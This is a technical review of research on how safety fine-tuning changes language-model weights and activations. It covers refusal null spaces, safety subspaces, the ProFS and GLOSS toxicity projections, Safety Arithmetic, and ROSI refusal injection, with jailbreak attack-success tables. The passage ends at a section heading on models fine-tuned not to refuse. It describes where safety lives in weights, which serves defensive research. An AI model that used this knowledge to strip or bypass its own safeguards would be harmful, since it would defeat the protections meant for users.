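Refusal in a chat model differs considerably from toxicity in a base model. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied a small artificial version of refusal. Each input combined an operation with text to apply it to, and the combination determined whether the input was unsafe, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but harmful with "bomb". They trained a model with about 3 million weights to follow such instructions, then to answer unsafe ones with a single refusal token. For the refusal training, they compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which also trains the model against the unwanted answer.

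They then examined how safety training changed each MLP matrix, $\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}$. They describe this change as minimal, although they mainly measured its direction and the inputs it affects, not its size.

For an input $a$, the new matrix produces $W_{\text{before}}\,a + \Delta W a$. The second term was large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. It also pointed mostly in directions that the original matrix could not produce, known as the left null space of $W_{\text{before}}$. Safety training had therefore added a new component to the activations of unsafe inputs and left those of safe inputs nearly unchanged. In the deeper layers, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. The unsafe cluster spread mainly along one direction, which accounted for about 62% of its total spread by the paper's measure, compared with 12% for the leading direction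 of the safe cluster.

Part of the null-space result follows from the shape of the matrix. The first MLP matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs can fill at most a quarter of the available dimensions, and even a random change would fall mostly outside them. A comparison with a model given the same kind of fine-tuning without any refusals is better evidence, because that model's weight change fell outside the original outputs much less. The pattern also held for the second MLP matrix, which turns 768 numbers into 192 and so leaves less space outside its outputs.

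These results are encouraging for editing, since a change that acts only on unsafe inputs should do little harm to the model's other behaviour. Jain and colleagues tried such an edit by adding up to one and a half times $\Delta W$ to the original weights. For the model with supervised safety training, adding more than the full $\Delta W$ increased resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) and preserved accuracy on safe inputs. They did not see the same benefit for DPO or unlearning, which had already produced stronger safeguards.

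A drawback of this specialisation is that $\Delta W$ had little effect on successful jailbreaks, which produced activations similar to those of safe inputs. Making $\Delta W$ larger will not help much with inputs that barely activate it.

This is less certain for large models. The researchers compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions, and found similar clusters in the chat models. In Llama-2, the weight change also lay largely outside the outputs of the original matrices. But Meta had not released a version with instruction training and no safety training, so the experiment cannot show which kind of training produced the pattern.

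### Whether safety has its own subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether there is a separate safety component to edit. Several methods for keeping models safe during fine-tuning assume that the main directions of an alignment update define a safety subspace (the set of all combinations of those directions), which developers can protect or filter separately from everything else.

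The researchers tested the assumption on five models, two Llama and three Qwen 2.5, with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each, they computed two candidate subspaces from differences in weights. One used the difference between the base model and the developer's aligned version, and the other used the difference between the base model and a version the researchers had fine-tuned only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned the aligned and safety-tuned models on mathematics problems, harmful answers, or a mixture, and compared the resulting weight changes with the candidate subspaces.

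Harmful updates fell inside the candidate subspaces about as much as mathematical ones did, and neither kind fell inside them more than inside random subspaces of equal size. If the subspaces were specific to safety, the harmful updates should have fallen inside them more than the mathematical ones. Keeping only the part of an update inside a candidate subspace did preserve more of its effect than keeping an equally large random part, but this was true of both mathematical skill and harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a model is generally sensitive to change along the directions in these subspaces.

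Filtering the mixed updates gave a similar result. In Qwen-2.5 3B, training on the mixture raised accuracy on school mathematics from 61% to 73% and a harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99 on a 1-to-5 scale. After projection with half of the alignment directions, the model kept a third of the accuracy gain and 42% of the increase in harmfulness. With random directions, it kept a quarter of the accuracy gain and 19% of the increase in harmfulness. The alignment directions separated the two effects no better than random directions did.

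They also measured how far the updates overlapped with each other. For each update they took the smallest set of leading directions that contained a chosen share of its squared size. If the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are the directions for two updates, and $k_V$ and $k_W$ are their numbers, the overlap is

$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $Q_V^\top Q_W$. The overlap is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. In a ten-dimensional space, two planes that share one axis and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5, while two random planes have an overlap of 0.2 on average.

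All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance. In the aligned models, the mathematical and harmful updates overlapped most, more than the harmful and alignment updates did. One possible reason is that the mathematical and harmful fine-tunes started from the same checkpoint, whereas the alignment update started from the base model. That cannot be the whole explanation, because in the models fine-tuned only on safe answers, the mathematical and safety updates overlapped most. The results also held for a model safety-trained with DPO alone. No single layer separated safety from general learning.

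However, the measure ignores sign, so two updates that push in exactly opposite ways along the same directions have an overlap of 1. A high overlap between a safety update and a mathematical one shows that they use the same directions, but not whether one would strengthen or weaken the other.

The last experiment measured the same overlap in activations, using 5,000 mathematical prompts and 5,000 from each of two harmful sets. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematical set. This finding and the clusters that Jain and colleagues found can both be true, because groups of activations can be separate even when their leading subspaces overlap. Suppose that harmful prompts produce activations $(x, 1)$ and harmless prompts produce $(x, -1)$, where $x$ varies between $-10$ and $10$ in both groups. Nearly all the variation is along the first axis,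 so the leading subspaces are identical and the overlap is 1. But the second coordinate separates the groups perfectly, and the usual method for finding a safety direction, which subtracts one group's average from the other's, would recover it.

Ponkshe and colleagues claim more than this evidence supports when they say that safety alignment is "not linearly separable". Their results argue most strongly against methods that protect or remove the leading directions of an alignment update, since those directions also carry much of the model's ability to learn other things. The results are weaker evidence against editing along a single contrastive direction, because even the smallest subspace they tested contained 1% of the available directions, which is 40 for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns.

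The entanglement they report is also compatible with Springer and colleagues' finding that a few directions dominate the curvature of a model's safety score. A direction can matter a great deal for both safety and mathematics, in which case an edit along it would affect both.

### From a visible structure to a working edit

Finding a structure in a model does not prove that editing it will make the model safer. Yang and colleagues found 14 value vectors in Mistral-7B and three in Gemma-2-2B whose nearest tokens included toxic words. Patching these vectors reproduced only 0.63% of DPO's effect in Mistral and 0.41% in Gemma.

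Similarly, an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain information about toxicity. The model may use other information to choose the next token. Subtracting the probe vector is a stronger test because it changes the output, but it acts only on the final layer. Editing an early layer's weights also changes the inputs to every later layer, and those layers may compensate.

The choice of direction can also determine what researchers find. When Yang and colleagues replaced their single toxicity direction in GPT-2 with three, they found that many value vectors pointed towards toxicity along one direction and away from it along another. Deleting such a vector could reduce one kind of toxic language and increase another, and an average score might show no change.

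The negative results from the subspace experiments may not apply to projection edits. The experiments projected the updates from fine-tuning, while a projection edit changes the existing weight matrix, which also contains what the model learned in pretraining. Its benefits and drawbacks could therefore be quite different.

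## Removing harmful directions from base and fine-tuned models

ProFS and GLOSS are projection edits that reduce toxic text. Base models produce such text readily, and classifiers can score it automatically. Safety Arithmetic subtracts a harm vector from a chat model, then steers its activations, and reports how often harmful requests succeed. Of the three, only ProFS has results for both a pretrained base model and a fine-tuned version of it.

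### How ProFS finds toxic directions

Uppaal and colleagues start with 500 pairs of short texts. One text in each pair comes from Wikipedia, and the other is a toxic counterpart that a language model generated. They run both through the model they want to edit and record one activation vector per text at each layer. With the toxic texts as the rows of $X^+$ and the non-toxic ones as the rows of $X^-$, the differences are

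$$T_0 = X^+ - X^-$$

These differences also contain information about very common words, which the model needs. To protect it, the researchers average the rows of $X^-$ to get a vector $\mu$ and remove that direction from every difference, a step they call centring:

$$T = T_0\left(I - \frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\right)$$

They then apply singular value decomposition to $T$. It yields perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, ordered by how much of the total squared size of the rows each one accounts for. The top $k$ directions form the toxic subspace, and the edit projects them out of the second MLP matrix, which holds the value vectors, in the upper layers:

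$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^\top, \qquad W' = (I - P)W$$

In GPT-2 medium, Uppaal and colleagues remove two directions from each of the last ten layers (15 to 24). In larger models, they remove ten directions per layer. They chose the number of directions, $k$, by cross-validation, starting from a statistical estimate of the rank.

Suppose activations have only three coordinates, which stand for common words, toxicity and topic. In one pair, the toxic text is at $(5, 3, 1)$ and the non-toxic text at $(4, 0, 1)$. In a second pair, they are at $(3, 2, -1)$ and $(5, 0, -1)$. Subtracting the non-toxic text from the toxic text gives $(1, 3, 0)$ and $(-2, 2, 0)$. The average of the two non-toxic texts is $(4.5, 0, 0)$, so centring sets the first coordinate of each difference to zero, which leaves $(0, 3, 0)$ and $(0, 2, 0)$. The leading direction is then the toxicity axis.

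The researchers interpreted the real directions by multiplying them by the model's output embeddings, which shows the tokens each direction promotes most. In layer 14 of GPT-2, these were commas and words such as "the" and "and" for $\mu$, swear words and insults for the top two singular directions, and words about topics such as politics for the next two. The second singular direction also promoted "really" and "kinda", so removing it probably makes the model's writing more formal as well as less toxic.

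### The factor model and mislabelled pairs

The method rests on a model of what each activation vector contains:

$$x_i^+ = a_i^+\mu + Bf_i + \tilde{B}\tilde{f}_i + u_i^+, \qquad x_i^- = a_i^-\mu + \tilde{B}\tilde{f}_i + u_i^-$$

Here $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the amounts of the common-word component, the columns of $B$ are toxic directions, the columns of $\tilde{B}$ are topic directions, and $u_i^+$ and $u_i^-$ are noise. The vectors $f_i$ and $\tilde{f}_i$ give the amount of each toxic and topic direction in pair $i$. Subtracting one text's vector from the other's cancels the topic term, and centring removes the common-word term, leaving only the toxic term and some noise. Uppaal and colleagues show that the error in the recovered subspace is at most proportional to the noise size divided by the strength of the weakest toxic direction. Using more pairs generally reduces this error.

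The cancellation is only approximate, because the two texts in a pair do not always share a topic. In one published example, the "toxic" counterpart to a passage about netball associations adopting a policy after a scandal is an inoffensive text about a cancelled netball tournament. Imperfect pairs like this may explain why topics appear among the leading directions. If $k$ is too large, the edit also removes these topic directions.

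Swapping the labels of a pair changes its difference $t_i$ to $-t_i$. The directions that ProFS uses are the eigenvectors of

$$T^\top T = \sum_i t_i t_i^\top$$

and each term is the same for $t_i$ and $-t_i$. In the example above, swapping the second pair turns $(0, 2, 0)$ into $(0, -2, 0)$. The average difference along the toxicity axis falls from 2.5 to 0.5, which would weaken the contrast method that subtracts one average from another. The sum of squares stays at 13, so ProFS still finds the axis.

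When the researchers swapped half of the labels, the toxicity of GPT-2 edited with ProFS rose only from 26.83% to 28.15%. The toxicity of the DPO model rose from 37.61% to 51.40%, which is worse than the original model. The small change in ProFS probably comes from centring, because $\mu$, the average of the texts labelled as non-toxic, depends on the labels. That average barely moves because the toxic and non-toxic texts have almost the same average direction.

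Because ProFS ignores the labels, it finds the axes along which the paired texts differ but does not identify which end of each axis is toxic. Projecting out an axis removes both ends, including any shift towards the non-toxic end that DPO has produced.

### How the edit relates to DPO

Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step. They derive the connection for a simplified model that predicts one token $y$ from an activation $x$:

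$$\pi_W(y \mid x) \propto \exp(w_y^\top W x)$$

The vector $w_y$ is the output embedding of token $y$. Apart from its sign and a constant, the first DPO gradient is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_{y_i^+}(x_i^+)^\top - w_{y_i^-}(x_i^-)^\top\right)$$

This is also a difference between toxic and non-toxic activations, but each activation is first multiplied by the embedding of a different token, so the common-word and topic terms no longer cancel within a pair. They shrink only as the average includes more pairs, which would explain why DPO needs more data.

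The derivation does not show that ProFS and DPO are equivalent. It covers only the first gradient step of a logistic model with one weight matrix, whereas DPO trains a nonlinear network over many steps. In the simplified model, the toxic directions appear in the inputs to $W$, but ProFS removes them from the outputs of $W$. A gradient step also changes the weights by a small amount that depends on the learning rate, while a projection removes the whole component along the toxic directions at once.

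A measurement on the real GPT-2 is more persuasive. The researchers computed the first DPO gradient $G$ for the second MLP matrix in each layer and measured the fraction of its norm that lies in the toxic subspace, $\lVert PG \rVert_F / \lVert G \rVert_F$. This fraction was well above the value for a random matrix, and it was higher in later layers and with more preference pairs. DPO therefore begins by changing the weights partly along the directions that ProFS removes.

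Projecting out the toxic subspace after DPO discards $P\Delta$, the part of the DPO update $\Delta$ that lies inside that subspace. If DPO works mainly through that part, the combined benefit of the two methods should be less than the sum of their separate benefits. The combined benefit could still be close to that sum if DPO works mostly through small changes across the rest of the network, as the activation-patching experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest. Uppaal and colleagues did not report editing a model after DPO. Their implementation notes list Zephyr, whose developers ran DPO on a fine-tuned Mistral, but the paper contains no Zephyr results.

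### Results on GPT-2

On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, GPT-2 medium had a toxicity score of 48.00%. DPO on 2,000 pairs lowered it to 36.36%, and the ProFS edit on 500 pairs lowered it to 26.83%. ProFS damaged ordinary prediction more, raising perplexity from 29.70 to 32.50, compared with 29.86 for DPO.

ProFS had its largest advantage over DPO when there was little data. With 50 preference pairs, ProFS lowered toxicity to 30.64%, compared with 47.38% for DPO. Going from 500 to 1,000 pairs made almost no difference to the results of either method.

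The result does not show that ProFS outperforms fully trained DPO. Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium with DPO on 24,576 pairs from the same dataset and lowered its toxicity by 54%, compared with 44% for ProFS. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the two papers score toxicity differently, as shown by their different starting values for the same model and prompts.

Centring was essential. $\mu$ is almost identical to the leading singular direction of the uncentred differences, so without centring, one of the two directions that the edit deleted was the one for common words, and GPT-2 produced gibberish.

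The choice of layers mattered just as much. Editing layers 10 to 20 instead of 15 to 24 gave a toxicity of 32.04% and a slightly lower perplexity of 30.37. Editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity to 74.63%, far above the original model, and editing every layer left it at 49.80% with a perplexity of 46.25. A projection can therefore make a model more toxic if it acts on layers where the leading differences represent something other than toxicity.

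Edits to the upper layers hardly interacted. When the researchers edited layers from 11 upwards one at a time, the summed changes in the probabilities of selected tokens were nearly the same as when they edited the layers together. Swapping in layers from the DPO model one at a time also gave nearly additive changes. These results cover only token probabilities on one small base model and do not show how ProFS and DPO would combine.

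### Mistral before and after supervised fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues also edited Mistral 7B, a base model, and Mistral-SFT 7B, a version of it with supervised fine-tuning for chat. For each, they used the model itself to compute directions from 500 pairs, then removed ten directions per layer. This is the closest test of whether a projection works as well on a tuned model as on its base.

Editing reduced capability only slightly in both models. Average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 64.23% to a reported 63.59% for the base model and from 63.59% to 63.23% for the SFT model. However, the edited base model's scores on the individual tasks average 63.18%, which makes its loss 1.05 points instead of 0.64.

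| Task | Mistral, change after edit | Mistral-SFT, change after edit |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −1.96 | −0.55 |
| RTE | −2.53 | −1.81 |
| HellaSwag | +0.47 | +1.28 |
| WinoGrande | −2.99 | −1.42 |
| ARC Easy | −0.21 | −0.84 |
| ARC Challenge | +0.85 | +0.51 |
| OpenbookQA | −1.00 | +0.20 |
| Average of the seven | −1.05 | −0.38 |

The SFT model lost less on average, but the difference is too small to interpret because the published standard errors for the individual tasks imply an error of about 0.6 points on each seven-task average. Comparing the models question by question would reduce the uncertainty, but the paper gives only totals. Both models lost most on WinoGrande (pronoun resolution) and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), and both gained slightly on HellaSwag and ARC Challenge. Fine-tuning therefore does not seem to have made the toxic directions noticeably more entangled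 with these abilities.

Even if the edit has equal drawbacks for both Mistral checkpoints, it may not benefit them equally. Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as almost always more effective than DPO at reducing toxicity across the five models in their study, but this compares the two methods, not the two checkpoints. Mistral-SFT had also received only general chat fine-tuning, without DPO, whereas heavy safety training could leave much less for the edit to remove.

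Uppaal and colleagues also tried ProFS on broader preferences, but only on the base Mistral. They used 500 pairs from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o mini preferred the ProFS model's answers to the original model's 78.2% of the time, and the DPO model's answers to the original's 74.1% of the time. The preferred answer was not always the safer one. Asked how to build a phishing site, one edited model replied that you can't, then that you can try, then that you'll probably succeed but also get caught. GPT-4o mini preferred this to the original model's reply, which said it was impossible and explained website encryption.

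### GLOSS and directions shared across layers

In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that ProFS is vulnerable to noise because it computes separate directions for each layer, and some layers hardly represent toxicity. They repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and Qwen3-0.6B-Base. In some layers, the top tokens for the leading direction included swear words, but in others, including the first and last, they were unrelated to toxicity. In the last layer of Qwen3, for example, they included "Conference" and "Broadcasting".

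Duan and colleagues also tested a simpler method, deleting individual toxic value vectors. Removing the 500 vectors closest to a toxicity probe lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3. They attribute this to the remaining vectors, which can produce toxic text in combination. These include vectors that favour swear words when their activation is negative, a kind that Yang and colleagues also found. The effect may also have been small because GPT-2 medium has about 98,000 value vectors, so the experiment left more than 99% of them in place.

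GLOSS, the method that Duan and colleagues propose, replaces the separate directions with one set for the whole model:

1. It computes candidate directions in each layer from 500 text pairs, as ProFS does.
2. It decodes each candidate into its most favoured tokens and calculates what share of them appears on a list of offensive words.
3. It keeps the candidates whose share is well above the average and uses principal component analysis, a relative of singular value decomposition, to combine them into a few perpendicular directions.
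4. It projects those directions out of the MLP output matrices in a chosen range of layers.

The resulting subspace is small, with between 5 and 14 directions out of the 2,560 to 5,120 in the larger models they edited.

The evidence that toxic directions are shared across layers is mixed. Directions from neighbouring layers were often nearly identical, but directions from more distant layers differed. Duan and colleagues also added 100 times a middle-layer direction to the average activation in the first and last layers, and found that the results decoded to swear words. This is weak support because the decoding uses the same output matrix at every layer, so a large enough multiple of a toxic direction will decode to the same words as the direction alone, whatever it is added to.

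The table gives toxicity on the same 1,199 prompts, with perplexity in brackets. DPO used 2,000 pairs, and both edits used 500.

| Model | Original | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-base | 0.471 (11.85) | 0.368 (12.85) | 0.277 (14.67) | 0.262 (14.03) |
| Qwen3-8B-base | 0.452 (10.60) | 0.392 (11.28) | 0.317 (12.47) | 0.253 (11.38) |
| Qwen3-14B-base | 0.469 (9.67) | 0.292 (9.92) | 0.227 (10.75) | 0.214 (10.14) |
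| Llama3.1-8B | 0.427 (9.71) | 0.275 (10.71) | 0.296 (11.59) | 0.245 (11.16) |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.424 (15.76) | 0.291 (15.16) | 0.231 (18.76) | 0.228 (17.37) |
| GPT-J-6B | 0.453 (13.24) | 0.367 (13.96) | 0.374 (14.53) | 0.283 (14.27) |

Of the three methods, GLOSS had the lowest toxicity on every model and DPO had the lowest perplexity. DPO also had lower toxicity than ProFS on Llama3.1-8B and GPT-J-6B, although Duan and colleagues write in their introduction that GLOSS and ProFS both substantially outperform DPO. On four of the models, GLOSS started its edit at an earlier layer than ProFS, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the directions chosen from the effect of the layers chosen. Both methods edited the same layers on Llama and Gemma, and GLOSS's toxicity was lower by 0.051 on Llama but only 0.003 on Gemma.

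Two checks suggest that the choice of directions matters. Removing the same number of random directions from Qwen3-8B-base left toxicity roughly unchanged at 0.462 and raised perplexity to 13.83. Skipping the comparison with the offensive-word list gave a toxicity of 0.298 and a perplexity of 15.24.

That list also limits what GLOSS can find. Most of the directions it selects favour profanity and sexual vocabulary, and the classifier scores only the first ten tokens of each continuation. One test prompt begins a vulgar phrase about someone having their head in the wrong place. The original Qwen3-14B-base completed it with the expected word and received a toxicity score of 0.855. The edited model wrote "your posterior", which kept the insult but scored only 0.011. A lower toxicity score on this test therefore does not guarantee that the model would refuse a politely worded request for help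 with a crime.

These tests also used pretrained checkpoints. Three of the six models have "base" in their names, and none of the other three is an instruction-tuned release. Duan and colleagues attacked the edited Qwen3 models with automated jailbreaks and found that their toxicity stayed low, but base models have had little or no refusal training for a jailbreak to overcome. They have not yet shown whether GLOSS's gains carry over to a chat model, where training has already suppressed much of the same vocabulary.

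### Safety Arithmetic on chat models

*Safety Arithmetic*, an earlier study by Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), does not fill this gap. It covers "base", supervised fine-tuned and knowledge-edited models, but its two "base" models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, already had instruction training. The experiments therefore compare different kinds of further change to tuned models and include no model that had only been pretrained.

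The method has two parts. Hazra and colleagues first fine-tune a copy of the chat model on harmful answers, as Bhardwaj and colleagues do, to get a harm vector $\tau_H$, the reverse of a safety vector. They keep only the entries of largest magnitude, set the rest to zero, and subtract the trimmed vector $\tau_H'$ from the target model:

$$\hat\theta = \theta - \lambda \tau_H'$$

The other part of the method is activation steering. It pairs each of about 30 harmful questions with a safe answer and a harmful one, and records the edited model's activations. The main direction of the differences between the safe and harmful activations becomes a safety vector, which the method adds at every layer and token while the model runs. It then rescales each activation to its original length. The finished system therefore needs code at run time as well as edited weights.

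The table gives attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests.

| Version | Llama 2, AdvBench | Mistral, AdvBench | Llama 2, HEx-PHI | Mistral, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 19.81% | 60.96% | 42.42% | 54.55% |
| Untrimmed harm vector removed | 21.73% | 63.08% | 39.70% | 57.58% |
| Trimmed harm vector removed | 12.88% | 39.81% | 24.85% | 40.00% |
| Steering only | 14.62% | 44.23% | 23.94% | 47.58% |
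| Trimmed vector and steering | 6.15% | 24.23% | 11.82% | 35.15% |

Hazra and colleagues tested both models on five datasets. Subtracting the whole harm vector raised the attack success rate in nine of the ten cases, but subtracting the trimmed vector lowered it in all ten. The first result is consistent with the argument that an edit can do little to improve an aligned model whose safety score is already near its optimum. The second shows that these chat models were not at that optimum.

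These figures imply that the combined effect of the trimmed vector and steering, measured in log-odds, was larger than the sum of their separate effects in nine of the ten cases. In percentage points, it exceeded the sum in five cases and fell short in five. On HEx-PHI, for example, the trimmed vector alone lowered Llama 2's attack success rate by 17.57 points and steering alone by 18.48, a sum of 36.05, but together they lowered it by 30.60. This shortfall need not mean that the two interfere, because the resulting rate of 11.82% is close to the roughly 12.4% that independent effects would give on the log-odds scale.

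An edit to the weights and an activation vector can thus work together on an aligned model without much loss. The calculation doesn't cleanly test how the two interact, because Hazra and colleagues recompute the steering vector after the edit, which may adapt it to the new weights. One of the five datasets, NicheHazardQA, also supplied the harmful answers used to make the harm vector. Its results, including a fall from 31.55% to 5.69% for Llama 2, are therefore weaker evidence about new requests than those from the other four datasets.

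For the fine-tuned setting, Hazra and colleagues used two mathematics models and a code model. For the knowledge-edited setting, they started from Llama-2-7B-Chat and used ROME, a method that rewrites a single fact in one layer. Some of the new facts were harmful, and others were innocuous but still made the model less safe. Because ROME edits only one layer, they removed the harm vector only from that layer and its two neighbours. They report that the method greatly reduced unsafe behaviour in all three settings without much loss of usefulness. Because the treatment differed between settings, a difference in improvement would not show that the starting checkpoint was the cause.

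### What a matched comparison would hold fixed

These three studies include only one matched pair of a base model and its fine-tuned version, the two Mistral checkpoints. An experiment to answer the question could use Mistral, Mistral-SFT and Zephyr, which are the base, SFT and DPO versions of one model. Researchers could measure the effect of the same edit after each stage of training and test the edit combined with DPO, a combination that Uppaal and colleagues left out.

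The text pairs, layers, number of directions and scoring method should be the same for every checkpoint, because tuning them separately could hide a real difference between checkpoints or create a false one. Prompts are harder to match because chat models use a format that marks the user's turn, which base models don't need. Running every checkpoint on both plain and chat-formatted prompts would show how much the format affects the results. The prompts should also include politely worded harmful requests and harmless requests that mention dangerous subjects, since a toxicity score doesn't measure whether a model complies with the former or refuses the latter.

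Each checkpoint also needs a control in which randomly chosen directions are removed, as in the GLOSS experiments. Fine-tuned models may be more sensitive than base models to any change in their weights, or less so, and without the control this difference could be mistaken for an effect of removing toxicity. Researchers should report results in both percentage points and log-odds, because the checkpoints will start from different levels of toxicity.

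Researchers can compute the directions separately for each checkpoint, or compute them once on the base model and reuse them. Doing both would help explain a weaker effect on the tuned model. If directions computed on the tuned model restore the full effect, training has moved the toxic directions. If neither set works well, the tuned model probably relies less on these directions, leaving little for a projection to remove.

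## Strengthening refusal in models that are already aligned

Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI) adds to a direction associated with refusal, whereas projection edits remove a harmful direction. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tested ROSI in *Turning the Spell Around* on nine aligned models and on four models whose developers had fine-tuned them not to refuse. The study included no base models, so its results show only how the edit's effect varies among models that have already had instruction training.

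### How ROSI works

The researchers compute a candidate safety direction at each layer as the difference between the model's average activations on 50 harmful instructions and on 50 harmless ones. They then test the candidates on validation prompts. Among those that leave the model's output probabilities on harmless prompts nearly unchanged (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.1), they keep the one that produces the most refusals of harmful prompts. They scale this direction to length one and call it $\hat{s}$.

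ROSI then changes every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\, \hat{s}\, \bar{w}^\top$$

The vector $\bar{w}$ is the average of the rows of $W$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For an input $z$, the product $\bar{w}^\top z$ is the average of the coordinates of the original output $Wz$, so the edited matrix produces

$$W'z = Wz + \alpha\,(\bar{w}^\top z)\,\hat{s}$$

Abu Shairah and colleagues reason that this pushes the average input towards refusal. The formula does not guarantee this, because the average coordinate can be negative. Suppose $\hat{s}$ is the first axis of a two-dimensional space and $\alpha = 0.5$. An output of $(3, 4)$ has an average coordinate of 3.5, so the edit changes it to $(4.75, 4)$. An output of $(3, -5)$ has an average of $-1$, so the edit changes it to $(2.5, -5)$, which is further from refusal. The formula also does not link the average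 coordinate to whether a request is harmful, so only testing can show whether the edit affects harmful requests more than harmless ones.

Glass and colleagues credit this work with the amplification formula $W + a\,dd^\top W$, but ROSI uses a different one. The amplification formula only scales an existing refusal component. With $a = 0.5$, it would change $(3, -5)$ to $(4.5, -5)$ and leave $(0, 4)$ unchanged. ROSI would change $(0, 4)$ to $(1, 4)$, adding a refusal component where there was none. Findings about one formula may therefore not hold for the other.

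*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan et al., 2026) avoids the sign problem on average. It edits individual MLP neurons and attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each update uses $v^\top W$ in place of the average row, where $v$ is the safety direction for that part of the layer. The sign and size of the update depend on how the component's average output aligns with $v$. The edit strengthens components that usually push towards refusal, weakens those that usually push against it, and leaves unchanged those whose average output aligns little with $v$.

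### Results on nine aligned models

Abu Shairah and colleagues measured refusal on 550 harmful instructions and compliance on 512 ordinary ones. They also used several sets of jailbreak prompts, of which WildJailbreak was the hardest for most models. The table gives each score before and after the edit.

| Model | Refusal of harmful requests | Compliance with ordinary requests | Attack success on WildJailbreak |
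|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-Instruct | 98.4% → 99.8% (+1.4) | 99.4% → 99.0% (−0.4) | 42.3% → 8.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 99.8% → 100.0% (+0.2) | 98.8% → 99.8% (+1.0) | 3.5% → 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98.2% → 99.1% (+0.9) | 99.6% → 99.6% (0.0) | 14.8% → 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 79.5% → 92.7% (+13.2) | 99.2% → 95.9% (−3.3) | 18.7% → 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 90.4% → 99.3% (+8.9) | 98.6% → 91.4% (−7.2) | 91.8% → 58.8% |
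| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 89.8% → 99.6% (+9.8) | 99.6% → 98.6% (−1.0) | 93.7% → 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.8% → 100.0% (+4.2) | 100.0% → 99.0% (−1.0) | 90.7% → 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 98.9% → 100.0% (+1.1) | 100.0% → 99.4% (−0.6) | 81.2% → 43.9% |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 81.3% → 99.5% (+18.2) | 99.6% → 97.7% (−1.9) | 89.4% → 44.6% |

A few of the differences reported in the paper do not match its own scores. For example, it gives Llama-3.2-1B's loss of compliance as 3.9 points, but the difference between the scores is 3.3.

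Refusal of direct requests rose most in the models that started lowest. After the edit, Yi-6B-Chat refused about 100 more of the 550 requests, while Llama-2-7B-Chat refused one more, bringing it to all 550. A model that refuses nearly all direct requests can still be vulnerable to jailbreak prompts. Before the edit, Qwen2.5-7B refused 95.8% of direct requests but gave harmful answers to 90.7% of the WildJailbreak prompts. The edit lowered its rate of harmful answers to 36.7%. On the other jailbreak sets, the edit lowered every model's attack success rate unless it was already zero.

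The starting refusal rate does not fully explain the size of the gains. Llama-3.2-1B and Yi-6B started within two points of each other, but the edit multiplied the odds of refusal by about 3 in Llama and about 42 in Yi. The figure for Yi is imprecise because it depends on the three requests that the model still failed to refuse. The two models were also trained differently, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the starting rate the way a series of checkpoints from one model could.

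The edit reduced compliance with ordinary instructions most in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which failed to comply with about 7 of the 512 instructions before the edit and about 44 after it. General ability changed little. The average score over six benchmarks changed by less than 0.8 points for eight of the nine models and rose by 1.35 points for Yi. The largest loss on any one benchmark was 4.4 points, for Qwen2.5-0.5B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

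No independent group appears to have replicated these results.

### Whether the exact direction matters

The edit needs very little data. With one pair of prompts, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate from 89.8% to 99.1%. With 10 to 100 pairs, the rate ranged from 96.6% to 99.5% and did not rise steadily with the number of pairs. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that safety is a dominant feature of the activations. *RAS* (2026), which compares models by their refusal directions, offers some support. In its Llama reference model, refusal directions from five sets of prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.939.

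The edit also worked with a direction from another model. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have residual streams of the same size, so a direction from one can be applied to the other. The 14B model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 81.2% to 43.9% with its own direction and to 34.5% with the 32B model's. The 32B model's rate fell from 83.3% to 72.6% with its own direction and to 76.9% with the 14B model's.

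The researchers suggest that the larger model may have a more distinct representation of safety. But different networks may represent the same concept along different coordinates, so a direction from one would not normally represent that concept in another. The two Qwen models may happen to use similar coordinates, or pushing activations along many different directions may make a model refuse more. A control with random directions would help distinguish these explanations, as it did for Duan and colleagues' projection edit, but neither the transfer test nor the single-pair test included one.

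In Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-3B, the two models checked, editing only the layer that supplied the direction gave a modest gain. The gain grew with the number of surrounding layers edited and levelled off at 30% to 40% of the model's layers. Editing randomly chosen layers produced a similar trend on average, but the results varied widely between draws.

### Models fine-tuned not to refuse

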